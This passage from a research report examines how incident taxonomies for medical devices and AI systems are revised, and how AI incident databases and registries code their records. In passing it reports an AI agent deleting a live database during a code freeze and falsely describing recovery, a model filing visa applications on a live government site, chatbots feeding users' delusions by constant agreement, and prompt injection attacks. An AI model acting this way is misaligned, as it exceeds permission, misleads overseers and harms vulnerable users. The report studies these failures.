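Both calculations assume that future incidents will resemble past ones. Wang and colleagues studied incidents from 2016 to 2026. Agents became far more capable over that period, and in about two thirds of the incidents the system had little autonomy. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories. They also identify agents that act for parties with conflicting interests as a probable gap. None of the incidents involved such agents, so no calculation based on those incidents could estimate how often these agents will cause trouble.

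A moving time window reduces the problem by ignoring old incidents. Suppose an archive has 1,000 incidents and 20 types that have appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 2%. If 12 of the latest 200 incidents were the first of their type when they arrived, new types have recently been appearing at a rate of 6%. The estimate from the whole archive is lower because it includes early years when new types were rarer. An analyst can repeat the count each month with the latest 200 incidents to see whether the rate is rising.

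A shorter window shows changes sooner but gives a less precise estimate. Twelve new types in 200 incidents and three in 50 are both 6%, but the first is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 10% and the second with about 1% to 17%. A rise can also have other causes, such as a new law that brings in reports from companies that had never filed before.

Counting new types also doesn't show how common a new problem becomes, because each problem adds only one to the count. COVID-19 would have counted as one new type in early 2020, even as it came to dominate the reports. By contrast, the share of recent reports that fit no specific code would have risen with every case, provided that coders could record "term not available" separately from "insufficient information".

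## How taxonomies are revised, and how long it takes

However many reports are filed under "term not available", someone still has to define the missing category, persuade the organisation that maintains the list to add it, and wait for regulators and software companies to adopt the new version. For medical devices, this takes between about six months and two years from the day of the request, not counting the time before anyone notices the failure.

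### The route to a new device code

The rules of the IMDRF (2020) describe the procedure, and a progress report by the IMDRF (2022) gives the yearly timetable:

1. A regulator or an organisation with an interest in medical devices fills in a request form. The form asks for a definition, a place in the hierarchy, the reason for the change, its effect on existing terms and examples of an incident that would get the new code.
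2. The working group closes the list of requests on 1 September and reviews them over the autumn.
3. The IMDRF's Management Committee decides in January.
4. The IMDRF publishes the new list in the first week of March, with a log of its decisions.
5. Regulators and software companies update their own systems.

A request sent in late August 2025 could lead to a code in March 2026, about six months later, but one sent on 2 September 2025 would miss the deadline and have to wait until March 2027. Adoption adds to the wait. The FDA took until August to adopt the March 2023 release, according to Oracle's *IMDRF 2023 updates*, and Oracle's *IMDRF updates* gives the same months for 2024. If the FDA keeps to that pace, a new code reaches its list 11 to 23 months after the request. Manufacturers can't shorten the wait by asking the FDA directly, because it no longer adds codes at their request. Some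 other countries have implemented the terminology only partially, according to Casus Consulting.

The IMDRF does not accept proposals from individuals, so a nurse who keeps seeing the same unfamiliar fault would have to convince a manufacturer, a professional association or a regulator to submit one. The working group rejects a request it has turned down before unless the sender adds a substantial new reason. More cases of the same failure would presumably count as such a reason.

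In the latest cycle, the working group accepted 128 of 380 requested changes, or about a third. Few of these were new codes. The IMDRF (2026) release notes list 40 new terms, of which 28 describe patients' signs and symptoms. None describes a device problem, although the working group modified 43 of the existing terms for those. Earlier releases added a few:

| Release | New device-problem terms | Retired device-problem terms |
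|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the first two years come from the IMDRF's release notes (2023, 2024). Those for 2025 come from PMDA's *IMDRF不具合用語集*, in which the Japanese regulator compares the 2024 and 2025 lists term by term. The three terms added in 2025 cover material that fails to break down in the body as it should, unstable electrical impedance, and a device that stops unexpectedly during use.

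Devices may fail in new ways during a year that adds no device-problem terms, because the working group may have rejected proposals for those failures or nobody may have made any. The outcome of a request also seems to depend on who makes it. *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) covers the previous cycle, in which five regulators, two industry associations and three manufacturers made 140 requests. Regulators made slightly more than half of the requests, but industry received a disproportionate share of the rejections.

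One reason may be that the list exists to serve regulators. The IMDRF coding guide tells manufacturers to create their own codes beneath the official ones if they need more detail. They file reports under the official parent code. A manufacturer may therefore have a precise code for a new failure years before the regulator does, while the regulator's database shows only the broad one.

### An AI failure in twelve codes

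The twentieth example in the same guide is a failure of AI software that analyses chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia so that doctors look at those images first. The software missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The diagnosis came late, and the patient was admitted to intensive care.

The investigation found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had mistaken patterns common in people with COPD for normal variation. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The guide recommends twelve codes:

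| Subject | Recommended codes |
|---|---|
| Device problem | False negative result (A090803) |
| Component | Computer software (G02008) |
| Type of investigation | Event history log review (B24); analysis of information from the user or a third party (B15) |
| Finding | AI training/validation problem identified (C1010) |
| Root cause | Cause traced to AI training/validation process (D19) |
| Signs and symptoms | Pneumonia (E0733) |
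| Effect on health | Misdiagnosis (F13); delay to diagnosis (F04); delay to treatment (F05); disease progression (F30); exacerbation of an existing condition (F07) |

This is far more informative than the single MIT code on the Replit record. An analyst could distinguish the case from a false alarm, a broken scanner or an ordinary programming error, and retrieve every report in which a manufacturer blamed an AI system's training.

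The analyst could not tell from the codes what was wrong with the training. The FDA's definition of the finding covers any problem with training or validating AI (reproduced in CISMeF's *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified*). Its definition of the root cause covers both the process and the datasets (reproduced in CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*). Mislabelled images, too few elderly patients and a validation study at a single hospital would all fit the same two codes, and the second code adds little to the first.

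No code in the example records the update, so someone who searched these codes for failures that followed an update would not find the case. Yet the update may be the most useful detail for other developers. An effort to improve one ability seems to have damaged another. A developer could catch this by repeating the old tests before each release, whereas adding more X-rays of elderly patients would not necessarily prevent another such loss.

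The first report would contain even less, because before the investigation the manufacturer would know that its software had missed a case of pneumonia but not why. It would enter "results pending" for the finding and "conclusion not yet available" for the cause. The only two codes that mention AI belong to those two fields, so until the manufacturer updated the report, its codes would look the same as those for conventional software that had missed a disease.

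### Regular and urgent releases

MedDRA changes more often, with new versions every March and September. Its maintainers change the upper levels of the hierarchy only in March, but they can add terms at the two most specific levels in either version, so there are normally two opportunities a year to add a missing term.

The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019 and named the disease COVID-19 on 11 February 2020, too late for the version of 1 March. The special release that O'Hare and colleagues describe added the disease in April, about five months before the next regular release in September.

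The IMDRF can also publish outside its regular schedule. Its rules call for maintenance at least once a year, so it could issue an urgent release if a dangerous new device failure appeared. The IMDRF (2024) published release 2024.1 off schedule, but only to restore a missing definition.

An urgent release requires people to agree quickly on what a problem is and that it is urgent. COVID-19 had a name, a laboratory test and worldwide attention within weeks. A new AI agent failure would probably have none of these at first, and companies might describe it in different words.

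### Three delays

Other problems have taken much longer to get a code. In 1997 two doctors, Keech and Creech, described a woman with an anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system, next to her breast implant. The FDA announced a possible link between the implants and the cancer in January 2011, when it knew of about 60 cases worldwide. The US version of the International Classification of Diseases, which American hospitals use for billing and statistics, gained a specific code for the implant-associated cancer in October 2021.

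In the meantime, coders could correctly use the code for that type of lymphoma. But it didn't separate a tumour beside an implant from the same cancer elsewhere in the body, so counting its uses would not have revealed the connection to implants.

Prompt injection is a more recent case, from software security. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, after others had demonstrated it. OWASP put it first on its list of risks for language model applications in August 2023. MITRE added a specific entry for it, CWE-1427, to the Common Weakness Enumeration in November 2024.

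| Problem | First described or named | Specific code | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | April 2020 (MedDRA) | Under 4 months |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | November 2024 (CWE) | 26 months |
| Lymphoma linked to breast implants | 1997 | October 2021 (US disease classification) | About 24 years |

The delays in these three cases had different causes. In the lymphoma case, about 14 years passed before the FDA announced a possible link, and more frequent committee meetings could not have shortened that time. With prompt injection, specialists recognised the problem almost at once, but updating the list took longer. The three cases are well known and come from different lists, so they can't show how long a typical delay is.

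Anyone who tallied software flaws by CWE type in 2023 would have found no entry for prompt injection, however many such flaws people had reported. Researchers could still study prompt injection without an entry, because they could read descriptions of the attacks. Even when CWE adds an entry, it does not automatically join the shorter selection that the National Vulnerability Database uses.

### What a revision does to old counts

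A new code starts with a count of zero. Suppose a database receives 100 reports a month under "software malfunction", and 15 of them concern agents that delete data. If those 15 get their own code, the count for "software malfunction" falls to 85 and the count for the new code rises from 0 to 15. On a chart, it would look as if ordinary malfunctions had become rarer and a new danger had appeared, though only the list of codes had changed.

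The IMDRF's recent releases contain several kinds of change, and each affects comparisons differently:

| Change | Example | Effect on a trend |
|---|---|---|
| One code becomes two | In 2025, F1006 (inadequate treatment/disease progression) gave way to F1010 (insufficient treatment) and F30 (disease progression) | Analysts can't divide the old reports between the new codes without reading them |
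| A definition widens | In 2025, A0723 changed from a device found in backup mode to any unexpected change of mode | The count can rise although devices behave as before |
| A definition shifts | In 2025, A22 changed from actions with unintended results to difficulty using a device despite following the instructions | Reports before and after 2025 may describe different problems |
| A code disappears soon after its introduction | D1401 and D1402 joined the list of root causes in 2024, and the IMDRF retired them in 2026 | The trend covers two years at most |

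The split affects the chest X-ray example because one of its twelve codes, F30, did not exist in 2024. An analyst looking for AI errors that let a disease progress would find none under F30 before 2025, and would have to know to search for F1006 as well. Adding the counts for F1010 and F30 only roughly matches the count for the old code, because their definitions differ from the old one and a report with both codes would be counted twice.

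Changed definitions are harder to notice because the code keeps its number. A spreadsheet with ten years of reports under A22 looks like one continuous series. Storing the list's version next to each code at least shows where the meaning may have changed.

Larger revisions cause larger breaks in the data. In April 2010, the FDA put revised device codes into effect, keeping more than 60% of its problem codes and eliminating some, according to FDAnews' *Revised Codes for Device Problems Should Improve Trend Tracking* (2010). An FDA analyst said there had been a feeling that the codes "were not as good as they could be". The new ones may well have been better, but a researcher tracking one problem across that date would first have to check whether its code had been kept. Lalani and colleagues' search for deaths spanned the revision but largely avoided this difficulty because it relied on words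 in the narratives rather than device-problem codes.

A mapping, a table that links old codes to new ones, works well when two codes merge, because every report under either old code belongs under the new one, but it works poorly when a code splits. For the European Medical Device Nomenclature, a list of device types, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-3* advises companies to review each product separately when a code splits, and to record the old code, the new code and the release. It also warns them not to rewrite old submissions in a way that hides which code was valid at the time.

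MedDRA's maintainers similarly mark an outdated lowest level term as non-current instead of deleting it, so that coders stop using it but analysts can still interpret the reports that contain it.

A hierarchy can also reduce the break in the counts. If the new code for deleted data sits beneath "software malfunction", analysts can add up the reports under the parent code and all its subcodes and get 100 a month both before and after the change. The IMDRF guide recommends combining related codes this way. Combining them doesn't work if the earlier reports were scattered over several branches, as reports of an unfamiliar failure often are.

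Where the narratives survive, analysts can measure the break by coding the same sample under both lists:

comparability ratio = reports with the code under the new list / reports with the matching code under the old list

If 40 narratives in the sample count as software malfunctions under the old list and 34 under the new one, an analyst can multiply older counts by 0.85 (34/40) to make them roughly comparable with recent ones. This assumes that the sample resembles the older reports, which becomes less likely the older those reports are.

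Full recoding is more accurate but takes much more work. The experts who re-rated the antidepressant trials had to read 427 narratives, while the FDA receives over two million device reports a year. Language models could do a first pass, but they would introduce errors of their own.

Even perfect recoding of old reports tends to undercount past failures. Before a failure has a name, people who write reports don't know that its distinguishing details matter, and they leave some of them out. Once it has a code, they know to include those details, so a higher count in new reports than in recoded old ones may come partly from better descriptions.

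### When to add a category

If every revision breaks comparisons, adding a code for each odd report would be a mistake. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, used a more cautious rule to build a taxonomy of failures in agentic workflows, which are systems where a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. They started with 397 failures described in research papers, put each into their own words and merged the descriptions into a first list. They then tested the list on 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems:

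1. If a failure matched an existing definition, they gave it that code.
2. If it didn't, they set it aside with the other unmatched cases.
3. They added a type only when several of the GitHub records shared a mechanism that no existing type covered.
4. After each addition, merger, split or change of name, they went back over the records they had already coded.
5. They froze the list when this produced no more recurring unmatched mechanisms.

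Before any of this, a language model split the GitHub discussions into single faults, and people checked the splits. The model had no access to the taxonomy, so the taxonomy could not influence how the model separated one failure from another.

They merged labels that described the same mechanism, and separated failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signs, or remedy. For example, a request to an outside service can fail because the agent sent a bad request or because the service is down, but only the first failure needs a change to the agent.

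The final list has 65 types. The type for wrongly formatted input contains 65 GitHub records and none from the research papers, so a list based on the papers alone would probably have lacked it. Li and colleagues also compared their list with MAST, an earlier taxonomy of 14 failure modes that focuses on multi-agent systems. They judged that MAST could not express 39 of 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures. This is partly because the two taxonomies have different purposes, and MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

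Requiring several records before adding a new type keeps one-off accidents and misunderstandings off the list, but it also delays the recognition of rare, serious failures. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live government site would easily justify a new type if counted as 20 records, but if counted as one event with one cause, they would stay unmatched until something similar happened elsewhere. Li and colleagues don't say how many records are enough or whether they must come from separate projects, and 301 of the 467 GitHub discussions they used supplied more than one failure. An incident database that adopted the rule would do well to require records from separate events.

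The rule also depends on coders noticing when a case fits no existing type. When a second person independently coded 150 of the GitHub failures, kappa for failure type was 0.65, which leaves considerable disagreement. If one coder forces an unfamiliar case into an existing type and another leaves it unmatched, the number of unmatched cases depends partly on who did the coding.

Li and colleagues then tested the frozen list on 69 failures from 12 newer studies, published between July 2025 and September 2026. All but one fitted an existing type. With so few records, up to about 7% of such failures could need a new type at the 95% confidence level, and the true uncertainty is greater because the records come from only 12 studies. The 65 types also include general codes for failures whose exact mechanism is unclear, so some of the failures may have fitted only a general code.

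The exception was a record of "context collapse", which Li and colleagues called a candidate for a new type, but they left the list unchanged. On its request form, the IMDRF asks only for examples of an incident that would get the proposed code, so a single well-described case might be enough to start a request. Under Li and colleagues' rule, context collapse cannot become a type until more cases are found, and someone has to keep the original description so that later coders can recognise them.

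## How AI incident databases classify their records

AIID stores the full text of the source accounts for each incident. Taxonomies are optional additions, and several organisations can label the same incident in their own way.

### Source reports and optional labels

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to keep evidence separate from summary. A report is a source document, such as a news article, with its complete text. Editors remove advertisements and menus from it but must not rewrite it. An incident is the editors' account of the event, usually one paragraph of about 500 characters.

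Five hundred characters is roughly 80 words, which is enough to report that Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, but leaves little room for the ignored warnings, the false statement about recovery and the database shared with testing. Readers must look for those details in the attached reports.

Outside groups supply the AI Incident Database's taxonomies. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) says that a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate existing ones, and that its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. The policy also favours contributors who will keep applying their taxonomy to new incidents.

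Using several taxonomies lets researchers ask different questions about one event, such as who was harmed and which technical fault was responsible, but nobody has to complete the labelling. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly all records had the basic fields, such as the date and the alleged deployer, but that contributors had filled in the taxonomy fields inconsistently.

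| Taxonomy | Main question | Who assigns the labels | Incidents labelled on AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | What harm occurred, and to whom? | Two people, independently | 214 (in 2024) |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | What was the technical cause? | Experts in machine learning and AI safety | 188 (in 2024) |
| MIT taxonomies | What kind of risk was it, and who or what caused it? | A language model | 988 |

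The 2024 figures come from Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, when AIID had just over 750 incidents. It now has at least 1,600, because the tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* classifies that many on its website. The labels in the table would cover about 13%, 12% and 62% of 1,600 incidents.

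CSET, the Georgetown research centre, gives a higher total of nearly 300 incidents for its own taxonomy, but it stopped annotating in June 2024, a year before the Replit deletion. A chart of AIID by CSET's categories would therefore show very little about the recent failures of AI agents, even if the categories suited those failures well.

### What each taxonomy records

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists the four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm: an entity that experienced the harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Annotators separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also record the sector, how independently the system operated, and whether the incident happened during a test.

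Some AIID incidents don't meet this definition. For example, annotators recorded differential treatment based on race in 43 incidents, but only 37 of those counted as AI harm. A chart restricted to AI harm leaves out the other six, although their reports are still in the database.

The GMF taxonomy looks for technical causes, which news articles seldom explain. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, ask annotators to work from what is easy to establish towards what they have to infer:

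1. They identify the system's goal from the reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which technologies and failures other annotators recorded.
3. They use those examples and their own expertise to infer the technology, and then the cause of the failure.
4. They mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning in a free comment.

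In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal was clearly translation. Annotators inferred that limited and unrepresentative training data were causes because the reports mentioned neural networks and the difficulty of handling many Arabic dialects.

With confidence labels, the Norwegian coders could have recorded a "potential" injury for the patient who might have hit their head. GMF annotators need this option mostly for technology and causes. The AI Incident Database lists 47 incidents in which a system definitely used a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition, and 39 in which it probably did. It lists only three in which the system's goal is uncertain.

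GMF was also designed with open tags, so an annotator who finds an unfamiliar cause can add a tag for it instead of choosing "other". Looking up similar incidents may discourage new tags, because annotators who have just read several cases of biased training data will be inclined to choose that cause again. GMF covers only technical failures, so it excludes cases such as a convincing deepfake, which can do great harm even though the software worked as its user intended.

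MIT's taxonomies cover far more incidents because a program applies them. One classifies the cause by who or what was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and when it arose. The timing label does little to distinguish incidents, since 958 of the 988 on the AI Incident Database's MIT page happened after deployment. The other taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and their subdomains, such as 7.3, the code on the Replit record.

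*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the program worked at first. A language model read all the reports on an incident, summarised it, listed the harms and chose the codes. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each harm. Mylius withheld the original reports at this stage because their commentary had led to misclassifications, so the model couldn't rate a harm that the summary had left out.

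The program also stores a short justification for each choice, which makes errors easier to trace. It can apply a new taxonomy to the whole archive, which would take people months.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor automatically tracks news media around the world in near real time, groups articles about the same event and adds labels for harm, severity and the people affected. It also includes hazards, events that could have led to harm but did not.

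The OECD monitor produces many more records than collections such as AIAAIC, which people curate. When Popchanovska and colleagues combined three collections, they got 7,027 entries from the OECD monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from AIID. But their language model found no response to an AI incident in 35% of the OECD articles, compared with 5% of AIID's. Some of these articles covered incidents that nobody had responded to yet, while others may not have described an AI incident at all. A new failure is more likely to be in the larger collection, but a reader will have to get through more irrelevant entries to find it.

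### How far coders agree

CSET's annotators worked in pairs. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the annotators' disagreements but did not eliminate them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms were particularly hard to classify because it is often impossible to know whether such a harm occurred or only could have.

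The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives figures on reviewer agreement for MIT's tracker, from a very small sample of 10 incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports and classified the incidents separately, using the same instructions. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act and only 0.31, a low score, for the severity of harm.

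The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a joint answer, which MIT used to test eight language models. Several models did at least as well as the human baseline on severity, cause and risk domain. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the baseline on every taxonomy.

This test somewhat favored the models. MIT compared their answers with the reviewers' joint answer, but compared the reviewers' individual answers with each other. The joint answer was probably easier to match, because discussion removes some of each reviewer's mistakes. MIT also improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents it used to measure the result. It plans a larger study with separate incidents.

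The model had to choose one subdomain for each incident, even if none fitted well. MIT suggests instead scoring how relevant each category is to the incident. This could help find new failures, because an incident that scored low on every category would stand out.

Popchanovska and colleagues tested their own labels on a larger sample of 300 records, which two people labelled without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of coders by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number either had used. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each person. The two people gave identical sets of labels to only 27% of the records. Both people and the model worked from the model's list of what organisations had done, not from the articles, so the test could not detect anything the model had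 left out of that list.

### A registry for agents

General databases don't consistently record what tools an AI agent had or what triggered its failure. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record these details. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and had 487 left after merging duplicates. Every record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it. The researchers keep another 52 leads in quarantine because they could not retrieve a supporting source. The quotation proves that someone made the claim, but not that every detail is true.

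If the source doesn't mention a fact, the registry records it as "unknown". This prevents the common mistake of treating silence about a safeguard as proof that there was none. The unknown entries also show how little the public learns about incidents. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

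Kumar and colleagues also mapped their records to OWASP's ten categories of agent risk. They marked 36 records as out of scope, mainly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. They assigned each of the other 451 to at least one category.

The registry's own list of starting points suggests that this coverage is less complete than it looks. Of the 113 records whose starting point is "other", at most 36 can be out of scope for OWASP, so at least 77 received an OWASP code despite fitting none of the registry's specific starting points. The two lists describe different things, so a broad risk category can be right for an event that began in an unusual way. But OWASP's list has no "other", so a count of its codes would not show that these incidents were unusual. For 175 records, the OWASP codes came entirely from rules, with no earlier choice by a curator.

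Nobody has measured how well independent coders would agree on the registry's labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's answers. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

The registry's fields also show more about the gap in the InjecAgent test set. Kumar and colleagues sorted its 1,054 cases by the kind of product an attacker would target:

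| Kind of product | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Workplace assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The registry's nine other kinds | 0 |

The tests therefore cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, and none of its 92 failures that happened without an attacker.

### Categories that came from reading incidents

Two teams started with existing lists, read large numbers of incidents and found that the lists were not enough.

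Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They began with harms and failures identified in earlier research. Two of them coded the incidents independently and met regularly to resolve disagreements.

Their final list has 41 harms, of which they consider only one new. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", which covers cases such as magazines that closed their submission portals after a flood of poor AI-written stories. Earlier researchers had written about AI's possible long-term effects on human creativity but had not described the effect it was already having on editors who had to sort through the stories.

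The list of failures changed more. It was based on a taxonomy of engineering failures, but many of the incidents involved systems that did what their users wanted. The researchers added categories for malicious use, undisclosed or unwelcome use, improper use and disputes over whether someone had used AI at all. Malicious use occurred 198 times, more than any other failure. People had known about fraud and fake pornography for years, but the old list lacked them because its designers had asked how engineers fail. Applying the list more carefully would not have added them.

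The researchers used the same codes for documented and assumed harm, so anyone counting the codes has to go back to the reports to tell the two apart. If a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, they coded the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and the researchers assumed that the advice was wrong and that she suffered as a result.

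The MIT list that Popchanovska and colleagues extended had 23 types of risk reduction, compiled from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. Their language model drafted categories from the reported responses alone, and only then did the researchers compare the drafts with MIT's list. They added nine types:

| What they added | Why the old list lacked it |
|---|---|
| Action by courts and police; action by regulators | It covered measures that an organisation takes itself |
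| Compensation; restrictions on sales | It mentioned remedies in general but not payments or withdrawal from a market |
| Denial | Denying a problem doesn't reduce a risk, so it did not count as a measure |
| Restricting a system; restricting its use; investigating an incident; training and support | It covered these only as part of broader types |

At least one added type appears in 77% to 81% of the records that the model classified, depending on the collection. These figures exaggerate how much the old list missed, because the most common addition, investigating an incident, is a narrower version of a type already on that list. Denial is a more fundamental addition, but it makes up only about 1% of the labels. Its true share is probably higher, since a company that says nothing rarely prompts an article.

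In both studies, people found the gaps by comparing a list with accounts written for another purpose. The frameworks behind MIT's list describe what a careful organisation should do. That does not include denying responsibility, but journalists reported companies doing so.

### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

A chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user can strengthen a false belief, such as that the user has made a great scientific discovery or has been chosen for a mission. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesized in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. In spring 2025, users and their relatives described such experiences on Reddit, and *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* soon reported similar cases.

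The MIT taxonomy already existed by then. A coder who applied its definitions to one of these cases would have had at least four codes to consider:

| Code | What fits | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | The user trusts the chatbot and depends on it | The chatbot kept confirming a false belief |
| 3.1, false or misleading information | The user ends up with inaccurate beliefs | The belief may have come from the user |
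| 1.2, exposure to toxic content | The chatbot may encourage harmful actions | Each message may look harmless |
| 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | The chatbot handles a vulnerable user badly | Nearly everything specific to the case |

Code 5.1 fits the delusion cases most closely, and they would have been easiest to notice there because few incidents have that code. AIID's page attributes 948 of its 988 incidents to the five largest domains, which leaves at most 40 for the other two, human-computer interaction (which includes 5.1) and social and environmental harm. Twenty delusion cases would therefore have been a conspicuous increase in 5.1, but less noticeable in the much more common 7.3. Even from a clear rise in 5.1, though, an analyst could not have told what was wrong, because the code also covers people who rely on a chatbot in a medical emergency or become emotionally attached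 to one.

Some cases might never have reached a coder. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that databases built around single events tend to miss harms that accumulate, and a delusion can grow over weeks of conversation. Atherton and McGregor allow an incident to be a "traceable episode" and count psychological harm, but they also tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. That question is very hard to answer about someone already prone to psychosis. The Agent Incident Registry would exclude most of these cases because it requires a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use.

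More suitable categories came later, and they are broad. In April 2025, the harm scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* had ten types, including physical harm, financial loss and toxic content, but none for psychological harm. MIT's June 2026 pilot study still used ten. The tracker now has thirteen, and the additions include "Psychological Harm" and "Epistemic Harm", which concerns people's knowledge and beliefs. AIID's October 2026 guide added "Epistemic integrity" to the interests that an incident can damage.

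None of these is a specific code for the reinforcement of delusions. "Psychological Harm" would group a man whose chatbot convinced him that he was a prophet with a teenager whose classmates made fake nude pictures of her, though the two cases need quite different responses, one from a chatbot developer and the other from a school. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found that most psychological harms in the incidents they studied involved malicious use, largely pornographic deepfakes. By this report's definition, the reinforcement of delusions is still a new failure mode in MIT's taxonomies and on AIID's list of harmed interests, more than three years after Østergaard's warning.

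A psychiatrist predicted this problem from knowledge of psychosis, and the people affected then described it in their own words. Their free-text accounts included a detail that the codes lack, that the chatbot kept agreeing. These accounts first appeared on forums and in newspapers. Neither counting codes nor reading the narratives in an incident database brought the cases to light. AIID relies mainly on published sources, so its editors could hardly have learned of the problem before journalists did.

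## A record design that keeps both codes and narrative

A database can't record failures that nobody reports, but the design of its records affects whether an unfamiliar failure, once reported, stays visible until similar cases turn up.

### What existing proposals do with a misfit

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose 30 fields for each incident and a taxonomy for sectors such as telecommunications and energy. They add useful fields that AIID and AIAAIC lacked, including the software version and the cause. But the taxonomy offers only four causes: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. If an AI agent managing a phone network wiped the network's settings after an engineer had told it to change nothing, none of these would fit well,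 and there is no "other" option. The coder could explain the problem in a summary of up to 250 words. The submitter could add details in a field for extra information, but the schema redacts that field along with the submitter's name and email address.

The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues leaves more room for free text. Reporters describe what the system did or failed to do, with the instruction "Avoid causal explanations." They then describe the suspected causes in a separate text field before ticking causes on a list. The list of harms has an "other" box, but the list of causes has only "unknown". A reporter who knows the cause but can't find it on the list has to tick a poor match or claim not to know, but the text field would still contain the correct cause.

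In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form after surveying 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. Organisations that receive reports wanted fixed categories, and people who file them wanted room for problems that no category covers, so the form combines menus with text boxes. The designers also moved the impact categories ahead of the detailed description to guide what reporters write. This probably makes reports easier to sort but, given Schuman and Scott's findings on lists, it may also lead reporters to leave out whatever the categories don't mention.

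In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) started from full written investigations of 22 failures in one personal-assistant system. If two incidents in a row matched none of the existing classes, Wu split a class or added a new one. Incidents that don't fit therefore lead directly to changes in the taxonomy, but few organisations could investigate every report so thoroughly.

### The parts of the record

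A record that borrows the best of these proposals would have five parts:

| Part | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | The reporter | Before seeing any list |
| What the reporter expected, and what was surprising | The reporter | Straight after the narrative |
| Technical facts and logs | The reporter, then the company | With the report and in follow-ups |
| Codes | A trained coder or a program | After the report arrives |
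| Residual codes, separately for each list | The same coder | When no term fits or facts are missing |

The reporter writes a few sentences of narrative before seeing the checklist, so the checklist can't shape them. The form saves and locks this text. It then shows the checklist, because checklists help people remember things, and a second text box for additions. An analyst can later tell what the reporter volunteered from what the checklist prompted.

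The question of whether a report involves child sexual abuse material has to come before the narrative. Longpre and colleagues put it first in their form, which directs reporters who answer yes to the proper authorities. Some of the experts they consulted wanted to limit free text in such reports because a detailed description could itself be illegal to distribute.

The **surprise field** asks what the reporter expected and what happened instead. Longpre and colleagues received a similar suggestion from researchers, a field for the expected behaviour alongside the observed behaviour. The answer could direct a reader to the unfamiliar part of a long account. However, it depends on the reporter's experience, since a well-known fault may surprise a new user and an engineer may have grown used to a strange one. The field should be optional because there is no evidence yet that it would reveal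 new failures.

The **technical facts** include the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, and a session number that lets the company find the logs. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug put an error page into the assistant's stored data, and the language model turned it into a news digest about a crisis at Hugging Face. The user would have reported that the AI made up a story, which is a familiar failure, and only the logs could connect the story to the error page.

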